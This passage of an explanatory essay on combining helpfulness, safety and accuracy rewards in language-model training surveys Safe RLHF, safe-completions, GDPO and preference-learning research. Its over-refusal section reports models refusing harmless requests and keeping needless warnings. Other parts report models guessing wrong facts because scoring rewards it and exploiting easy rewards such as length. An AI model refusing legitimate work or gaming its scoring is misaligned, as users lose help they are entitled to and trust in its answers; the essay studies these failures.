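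The limit applies to the average cost, so safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If nine refusals have a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. Its method counts negative costs as zero, so the same ten answers would average 0.8 and exceed the limit. With that change, only a few answers per batch stayed unsafe.

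A later comparison was also unfavourable to Safe RLHF. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B with several methods on data from the Safe RLHF project. Their method, GAPO, rescales the training signals for helpfulness and harmlessness so that neither dominates, instead of setting a limit on harm.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless answers |
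|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.4% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 83.8% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. Their own result looks different, since Safe RLHF raised helpfulness and barely changed the share of harmless answers. Dai and colleagues had much better figures, possibly because they used another model and three rounds with fresh prompts.

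Researchers have since changed how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure like DPO. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation.

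In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) maximise one main aim and set a minimum for each of the others, with a multiplier that rises whenever an aim falls below its minimum. They prefer minimums to weights partly because it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. Since a finite set of comparisons gives only a rough estimate of a model's safety, they apply the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

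None of these changes helps with the Prozac question by itself. The label covers the whole answer, and both the general advice and the bare refusal are within the limit. The choice between them then depends on whether the general advice gets a higher helpfulness score.

### Scoring the output instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes in wording could change that decision. A user asked the company's o3 model for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. The model gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound more sinister, although the information requested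 was the same.

Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the answer contains. For each safety-related request, the reward is

helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The next table applies the formula to the Prozac question with invented scores.

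| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| General advice and schedule | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Refusal with reasons and a referral | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The general advice now ranks first, as it should, but this depends on how severely the judge penalizes the schedule. If the judge considered the schedule a minor violation and gave the second reply 0.8 for safety, that reply would score 0.76 and win. The formula has no separate score for accuracy, so a false but reassuring answer loses points only if one of the two judges notices the error.

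Before this stage, the model learns to imitate three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Yuan and colleagues also rewrote the policy on crime, which had forbidden anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new version forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to wrongdoing. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. If the user states an intention to cause harm, it should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

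Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They tested one pair of models that differed only in safety training and another pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differed in many other ways. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about crime. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

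The large gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks because the rating scale favours answers close to those the new reward trains the model to write. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety education scores 2 and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. Human reviewers provide a better check because they never saw the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new controlled model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

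When the new models broke the rules, their answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model trained to leave out operational detail probably leaves out some of it even when it misjudges the request. All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own method.

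### Two terms that favour silence

If a designer gives an empty reply full marks for both accuracy and safety, only the completeness term lowers its score. Suppose an answer to a difficult medical question scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness, while an empty reply scores 1 and 0. The answer has the higher average, 0.575 compared with 0.5. If the designer then adds a safety score of 0.8 for the answer and 1 for the empty reply, the averages become 0.65 for the answer and 0.67 for the empty reply, which now ranks higher.

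Giving abstention zero points, as the net claim score does, removes its advantage in accuracy, but a safety judge that makes mistakes can still make refusing score higher than answering. If an answer has an expected net score of 0.5 and the judge wrongly deducts 10 points from 6% of such answers, the expected score falls to −0.1, so the model scores higher by refusing a harmless question. These penalties could also help start the collapse that Che and colleagues described, because they make it more likely that answering every training question loses points on average. This is an inference, since their experiments used trivia questions.

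Optimizing for harmlessness alone can make a model less helpful. In the GAPO comparison, it lowered helpfulness from 2.33 to −7.21. Caution about facts can have the same effect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of invented facts among the answers it attempted, but abstained on 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

Recent rewards therefore try to make silence expensive on harmless requests:

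- The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a reward for safety alone could teach a model to refuse everything, and adds terms for helpfulness and a low refusal rate.
- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores safety, usefulness and honesty. It puts safety first on harmful requests, but on benign ones it uses a minimum, so a perfect safety score can't make up for a useless answer.
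- *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful requests. On sensitive ones, a safe answer earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0.
- *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), on models that also read images, subtracts points for refusing a benign request.

These weights are easy to get wrong. In the points scheme for sensitive requests, adding the parts would score an unsafe, compliant answer at 1.0 and a safe refusal at 0.5. In early experiments, *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* penalized over-refusal about as much as it rewarded safety, which made the model swing between refusing too much and complying with dangerous requests. The paper then gave safety much more weight.

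Checking what the answer contains helps too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward based only on the form of the output, which favoured refusals so strongly that the model refused too often. Matching keywords against reference answers removed the main shortcut. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores separate segments of the model's reasoning, which lets the model consider a dangerous reading of a request and still arrive at a safe, useful answer. Scoring only the final output, even in detail, was not enough to teach the model to do both.

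### How often models refuse harmless requests

*OR-Bench* (2024) was the first large test of over-refusal, with 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are not, and a harder subset of 1,000. Recent models do well on most of the older tests, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in the hard subset. A separate classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused the other 6.2%, which is the only part a better reward would change.

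Counting refusals is unreliable. A program that looked for typical opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the program undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, includes replies that redirect the user to another topic, whereas OpenAI's method can reward such replies as helpful.

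Refusal rates vary widely between subjects and models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign prompts about biological research, though there were only 12 such prompts, each asked five times. DeepSeek R1 refused no prompts in the standard version of the test, even borderline ones, which isn't obviously better. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the testers framed the same prompts differently. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that they refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions for a care robot.

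The robot study found no correlation between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), however, found a strong correlation of 0.84 between safety and over-refusal. The prompts probably explain the difference. *SSP-Bench* uses questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a cautious model is bound to make more mistakes, while a harmless instruction to a robot may be easier to recognise. Safer training therefore need not reduce helpfulness much on clear requests, but it probably does on ambiguous ones.

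Models can also be too cautious without refusing. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) changed details about patients so that a warning no longer applied. The 28 models it tested often kept the warning even after acknowledging that the reason for it was gone. In a long answer, such warnings resemble filler claims, and counting refusals does not detect them.

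Some over-refusal comes from the wording of training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the stock refusal sentence in each example from the explanation that follows it. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests, with little loss of safety. Training on the stock sentences had encouraged models to react to superficial cues.

### Points for a useful refusal

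If an empty reply scores too well, a designer can also score refusals against each other. Under OpenAI's formula, the Prozac refusal with reasons and a referral scored eight times as high as the bare one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues the same aim without retraining. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the text towards explanations and alternatives.

People prefer partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail, to a flat refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 participants rate answers to requests with benign or malicious motives, and found that partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the nine language models examined rarely responded this way, and six reward models undervalued it.

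User ratings can't supply the safety score, because participants in the same study liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious. The study's version of partial compliance also has an honesty problem, since the reply is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld. GPT-5, by contrast, began its answer to the firework question by listing what it would not provide.

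Rewarding good refusals also gives the model more reason to refuse harmless questions when it is unsure how the judge will react. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has a helpfulness of 0.9, but a strict judge might wrongly give it zero for safety. If the only alternative is a bare refusal worth 0.05, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the judge accepts the answer is above about 6%. If a polite refusal with suggestions earns 0.40, that chance must be above 44%. Yuan and colleagues saw no sign of this effect on benign prompts, where helpfulness rose slightly, but they rated helpfulness only for answers that the grader had already accepted as safe.

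## Combining several aims in one number

The three-part rubric reward adds its scores, OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies them, and Safe RLHF maximises one score while limiting the average of another. Each method turns several scores into one number, which researchers call scalarisation. The methods give similar rankings to answers that are good or bad in every respect, but they can rank an answer differently if it is excellent apart from one serious fault.

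### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise a reward. The reward is a single number, or scalar, which they said can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of several aims. In one example, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

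Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent needs a separate reward for each aim. They argued that weighted combinations rule out some compromises, and that an agent that observes only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. They also found the pebble collector uncomfortably similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

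The dispute mixes three claims that a designer of rewards should keep apart:

- Some single number ranks the possible outcomes as the designer would.
- The designer can write that number down.
- Training on it produces the behaviour that it ranks highest.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the first claim holds. They start from a designer's preferences between outcomes, including gambles such as a coin flip between two answers. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

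- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, a coin flip between X and Z is better than a coin flip between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

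One can give each outcome a number so that the average number ranks every gamble correctly if and only if preferences meet all four conditions. A fifth condition applies when the agent collects its reward step by step and each step's reward can depend only on that step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, published in 2021, proves that such rewards cannot express some tasks. For example, an editor may accept British or American spelling in a biography as long as it doesn't mix them, but scoring each sentence on its own cannot reward this consistency. A judge that scores the finished text can reward it, so the first four conditions are enough for the rewards used on long answers.

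Those conditions still exclude some preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Suppose a designer ranks a helpful answer above a refusal and a refusal above a dangerous answer. Continuity requires that some gamble between the helpful and dangerous answers, perhaps with a 99.99% chance of the helpful one and a 0.01% chance of the dangerous one, be exactly as good as refusing. A designer who prefers refusing to every such gamble violates continuity. But anyone who releases a model that answers questions accepts some small chance of a dangerous answer, so this preference would be hard to hold consistently.

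Vamplew and colleagues raise the related case of strict priority, where helpfulness only breaks ties between equally safe answers. They note that no single number can represent such an ordering, which is true if safety can take any value. If safety takes only a few values, a weighted sum can put every pair of answers with known scores in the right order. For example, if safety rises in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 11 on safety makes one step worth 1.1 points, more than helpfulness can ever add. The sum can still violate strict priority when an answer's safety is uncertain. A 1% chance of losing one step of safety lowers the expected score by only 0.011 points, so a gain of 0.02 in helpfulness outweighs it.

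Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that fixed weights can't describe what an animal wants, because food becomes more valuable to it as it gets hungrier, and water as it gets thirstier. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but a single number can also be computed with weights that change with the circumstances. DPO and GRPO compare only answers to the same question, so a designer can weight accuracy heavily for questions about medicines and lightly for requests for stories.

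They are more persuasive on the second claim. Even if maximising some number would produce a squirrel's behaviour, they write, calling that number "survival" doesn't help an engineer construct it. They expect designers to find separate rewards easier to specify, and they want people to review the available trade-offs and adjust the choice after seeing results. Separate scores also help explain a bad outcome, because a developer can see which aim the model sacrificed. A developer can keep separate scores for long answers too, but GRPO still needs one number per answer to adjust the model.

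### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a developer can choose among three policies: one always complies, one always gives partial answers, and one always refuses. Their scores for helpfulness and safety are (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the weighted sums are w, 0.45 and 1 − w. Because w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, so the policy of partial answers never has the highest sum.

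All three policies belong to the Pareto front, the set of options where any gain on one aim means a loss on another. Vamplew and colleagues explain that weighted sums miss the parts of the front that curve inwards. The partial answers lie just inside the straight line between the two extremes, so a weighted sum always favours an extreme. Multiplying the two scores, or taking the lower one, ranks the partial answers first.

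A defender of weighted sums can reply that the developer has a fourth option, which is to flip a coin for each request and either comply or refuse. This policy averages 0.5 on both aims, so it beats the partial answers, which the table assumes all score 0.45 on both. Whether it is better overall depends on where the designer applies the product or the minimum.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety | Product of the averages | Average of the products | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
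|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin flip wins if the designer averages first, but it is worthless if the designer scores each answer and then averages, because every one of its answers is either useless or unsafe. Scoring each answer first suits most questions about safety, since each reader receives one answer and gains nothing from a refusal given to someone else. Averaging first makes more sense for quantities that add up across readers, such as the cost of running the model.

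Scoring each answer by the product of its helpfulness and safety also fits the theory, and GRPO can train on that product because it is a single number. The three-policy example therefore counts against weighted sums but doesn't settle whether one number is enough. But multiplying a policy's average helpfulness by its average safety breaks the independence condition, because it gives both extreme policies a value of 0 and a coin flip between them a value of 0.25.

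Bowling and colleagues show that a hard limit on an average also breaks independence and continuity. Suppose each answer has a safety margin, and the policy's average margin must not fall below zero. Detailed advice has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a margin of −0.2, which violates the limit, so cautious advice, with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a margin of 0, is the better choice. Now suppose the model refuses half of all requests, and each refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a margin of 0.4. If it answers the rest with detailed advice, the average helpfulness is 0.45 and the average margin is 0.1. With cautious advice, the averages are 0.3 and 0.2. Both policies now meet the limit because the refusals raise the average margin, so detailed advice becomes the better choice even though neither kind of advice has changed.

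Limits are better than weights for finding compromises. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two aims and a known Pareto front. They used DPO to train policies on comparisons that followed one aim, comparisons where both aims agreed, or comparisons that followed a weighted sum of the two. All of these policies missed large parts of the front. Maximising one aim while setting a minimum for the other came close to the front.

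### One serious fault under different rules

Suppose a user asks for a biography of a living botanist, and the model writes three replies. The first is thorough but includes her home address, which is accurate and could put her in danger. It scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. The second is a short biography that mentions where she works, and it scores 0.5 and 0.95. The third is a refusal, which scores 0.05 and 1. The designer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

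A common formula covers several of the possible rules. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 and scores s₁ and s₂, it is

score = (w₁ × s₁^q + w₂ × s₂^q)^(1/q)

where q is at most 1. Most papers write the exponent as p and call the family weighted p-norms. At q = 1 the formula gives the weighted average. As q approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂. At q = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which F1@K uses with equal weights to combine precision and recall. As q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, and the weights no longer matter. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, take the family from social choice theory, where a few natural conditions on combining people's interests lead to it.

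| Rule | With address | Short biography | Refusal | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (q = 1) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 | With address |
| Weighted product (q → 0) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.12 | Short biography |
| Harmonic mean (q = −1) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.07 | Short biography |
| Minimum (q → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Short biography |
| Safety of at least 0.5, then helpfulness | fails | 0.50 | 0.05 | Short biography |
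| Strict priority for safety | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | Refusal |

Under the weighted average, including the address lowers the score by a fixed amount, and the detail in the thorough biography makes up for the loss. Lowering the weight on helpfulness below 0.68 would correct this case. The problem is worse if the helpfulness score has no upper limit. If each true claim adds a point, a long enough biography can make up for any fixed penalty for the address. Adding criteria also reduces the effect of failing one of them. An answer with a score of 0 on one criterion and 0.9 on all the others averages 0.45 if there are two criteria and 0.81 if there are ten.

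The product and the harmonic mean penalise a low score more heavily the closer it gets to zero, but they still give some credit for improving either score. The minimum depends only on the worst score. The short biography would still get 0.5 if its safety fell from 0.95 to 0.5, so making an answer safer than it is helpful does not raise the combined score.

A hard limit gives no credit for safety beyond the limit either, and it treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as completely different. A limit applied to each answer is an ordinary single-number reward, and refusals can't offset dangerous answers. Under strict priority, the refusal wins because it is 0.05 safer than the short biography. When safety scores are finely graded, two answers almost never tie on safety, so helpfulness hardly ever counts. If the judge only labels answers safe or unsafe, strict priority ranks the acceptable answers just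 as a hard limit does.

The rules that sharply lower the total for one bad score also magnify judges' mistakes. Suppose five judges each score a different criterion, and each wrongly gives a good answer a score near zero 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 23% of good answers receive at least one such score. A single mistake brings the product or the minimum close to zero, but it lowers an equally weighted average by at most a fifth of the maximum score.

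Products and minimums also need a meaningful zero. If two answers score (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), with safety second, both rules favour the second answer. Adding 1 to every safety score changes the products to 1.2 and 0.75 and the minimums to 1 and 0.5, so both rules now favour the first. A weighted sum would rank the answers the same way before and after. This matters because a reward model trained only on comparisons learns the differences between scores but not where zero lies. Xiong and Singh deal with this by assuming a known baseline policy with a fixed average score. The net claim score has a clear zero but can be negative, and a weighted product can't use negative scores.

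Weighted sums also let developers change the weights without further training, using a method Xiong and Singh describe that trains one model for each aim and then combines the models' probabilities. This method works only for sums, so for other values of q they set a target for the combined score and approach it through a series of weighted sums, with weights that depend on which aims still fall short. But they apply the formula to the policy's averages, so their method would favour the coin flip over the partial answers in the three-policy example.

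They also propose learning the weights from how often people mention each aim when they state a preference. Frequency may be a poor guide to importance in long answers. Few biographies contain a home address, so few comparisons would mention one, but including one would matter more than most faults people mention often.

### Why changing the weights may not change the model

Even a well-chosen number may not produce the intended behaviour. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) object that fixed weights make results depend heavily on the designer's subjective choice and can let one aim dominate the others. When they trained GPT-2, a small older model, to write film reviews with a positive tone and a suitable length, a fixed weighted sum balanced the two poorly. Their method, PAMA, recalculates the weights throughout training. In the simplest case,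 it reinforces an answer only as strongly as the answer's smallest advantage over the average on any aim, and not at all if the answer is below average on one of them. It therefore works much like taking the minimum of the scores.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a point where no small adjustment improves every aim at once. This guarantee does little to narrow down which compromise the model reaches, because always complying and always refusing could both satisfy it.

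In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a case where changing the weights had little effect. They trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length point was much easier to earn. A small DeepSeek model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

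Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with GRPO and Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO.

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer within the limit | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers within the limit | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

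Before this training, the model answered correctly 55.4% of the time and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Under GDPO, the conditional reward made answers much shorter and slightly more accurate. Changing the weight of the length reward also had a steadier effect once that reward depended on correctness.

Safety may be the easy reward in long answers, because a model can earn full marks for it by refusing. If so, lowering the weight on safety might have little effect until the weight is low enough to allow dangerous answers. Giving the safety point only to answers that reach some level of helpfulness would remove the incentive to give a bare refusal, but also the reason to refuse a request that no safe answer can satisfy. Liu and colleagues didn't test either idea.

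### What adding the scores first leaves out

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to fix a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose the model writes two biographies, and each can earn one point for accuracy and one for safety. In one group, the first biography earns both points and the second earns none, so the totals are 2 and 0. In another group, the first earns only the accuracy point and the second earns none, so the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both groups end up with the same advantages, so the success on safety has no effect on the size of the training signal. The same division cancels the size of an error penalty when only one reply in a group attempts an answer.

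GDPO normalises the accuracy points and the safety points separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across all the questions in the batch. Before this rescaling, the biography that earned both points has twice the advantage of the biography that earned only one.

Liu and colleagues also write that GDPO can distinguish answers that reach the same total in different ways, but it does not do so in their example when the two aims have equal weights. Two of the three answers meet only the first aim and the third meets only the second. The normalised scores cancel exactly, so all three answers have an advantage of zero, as they do under GRPO. The same happens whenever two yes-or-no rewards have equal weights and every answer earns exactly one point.

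GDPO's measured gains over GRPO are moderate. On a test of using software tools, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO was 32.8% accurate and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did worse, with 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted output. On mathematics, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO in a few comparisons. With three rewards for writing software, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. Programs could check every reward in these experiments, so it is uncertain how well GDPO works with noisy judges of long answers.

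Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar method in *LongWriter-Zero* to train a model to write very long texts. They combined rewards for length, writing quality and format. For a 3,000-word essay, the length reward is highest between 2,700 and 3,300 words. They normalised each reward within its group before averaging the three, because a reward with a larger numerical scale could otherwise dominate the total. The model's rating on their writing test rose from 200 to over 600 during training, but this rise reflects the whole reward, so it is only weak evidence for normalising the parts separately. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality score doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy.

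Separate normalisation also discards information. Suppose three of four biographies have a safety score of 1 and the fourth has 0 because it contains a home address. In another group, the fourth has 0.98 because of a slightly careless phrase. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the fourth biography the same safety advantage in both groups. Adding the scores before normalising would preserve the difference between the two cases, as long as the biographies also differed on other scores. Separate normalisation therefore suits rewards with arbitrary scales, such as style scores, but is a poor choice for penalties whose size the designer set deliberately.

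### Comparisons that hide their criterion

A reward model can also combine several aims without anyone choosing a rule for combining them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, including who made the comparison and whether that person was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

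They prove that standard training on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating another reply, regardless of the margin. Suppose half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern safety, and three replies score (1, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 1) on the two aims. Each reply beats each of the others on exactly one aim, so all three get the same reward. The second reply would get that same reward even if it scored (0.45, 0.45).

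The ranking also depends on which other replies people compare. Suppose the data include a fourth reply that is slightly less helpful than the first and even more dangerous. The first reply beats it on both aims, while the other two beat it only on safety. Adding the fourth reply raises the first reply's average chance of winning to two thirds and leaves the other two at one half, so the dangerous first reply now ranks highest.

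Differences between people cause the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The information helps a minority a great deal and bothers the majority only slightly, but the comparisons count each person's preference equally, however strong it is, so training removes the information. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking is still correct when hidden context acts as similar random noise on every reply.

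To measure the effect, they trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, then tested the models on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The last column shows how often the models agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Comparisons used in training | Harmful reply preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
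|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Bai and colleagues suggested that large reward models handle mixed data by identifying the kind of request. Prompts that disguise harmful requests would prevent this, which may explain why the model trained on mixed data still scored the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time.

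The cautious version in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. The range is wide if people disagree about a reply or judge it by conflicting criteria. The reward is the value near the bottom of the range that the reply's score has only a 1% chance of falling below, so a helpful but harmful reply scores badly. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same model's average scores instead, it scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. They tested only the reward models, and a chatbot trained on these scores might behave differently.

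When the data show which criterion each person used, a designer can avoid the problem more simply by training a separate reward model for each aim and choosing openly how to combine their scores. Cautious scoring is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, for example because people understood the same instructions differently.

### OpenAI's published order of priority

Developers also rank their aims in written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the goals behind it can conflict and resolves the conflicts through a chain of command. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. For example, the model should put the safety boundary before a user's request for help making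 a bomb.

This is a form of strict priority, but it ranks instructions rather than scoring answers. It determines how a model should respond to a request for help building a bomb, but not how many useful details would justify one doubtful date in a biography. The training reward has to set that trade-off. The written boundary is absolute, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion formula cancels the whole reward only for violations that the judge considers severe.

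## Setting the price of an error

OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Any error penalty λ above zero gives this ranking. At λ = 0.25, a model should state anything it considers more than 20% likely to be true, but at λ = 99, it should state only what it considers more than 99% likely.

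A low penalty for errors would suit a brainstorming session about where Maria Claes might have left her lost notebooks, since someone will check each idea anyway. A high penalty might suit a question about the maximum dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with misstating the weight limit of a lift. A trainer who uses a single λ in the reward has to choose one penalty for all these uses.

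### Why guessing wins when errors are free

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". This sets λ to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring.

The model doesn't have the answer key, but it can assign a probability to each possible key. Every possible key accepts at least one answer other than an abstention, so the answers' probabilities of being accepted add up to at least 1. The list of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. That answer has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A model with no information about Claes's birthday would score about 0.003 points on average by naming any day of the year.

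Models do guess in this way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The proof requires every question to have an acceptable answer, so it doesn't cover tests in which "unknown" is the correct choice, such as a bias test that asks which of two people planted a bomb and gives no evidence against either. The proof is also only about test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring affects how models behave even if nobody trains on the test, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their test scores. They don't test this link experimentally.

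A model that guesses more can score higher on accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, although GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues mention that one could count a long answer, such as a biography, as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but they think it would be more natural to consider degrees of error. The strict rule has the same drawback as a gated reward, since if a model is going to make one mistake anyway, further mistakes don't lower its score.

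### The price of an error in current evaluations

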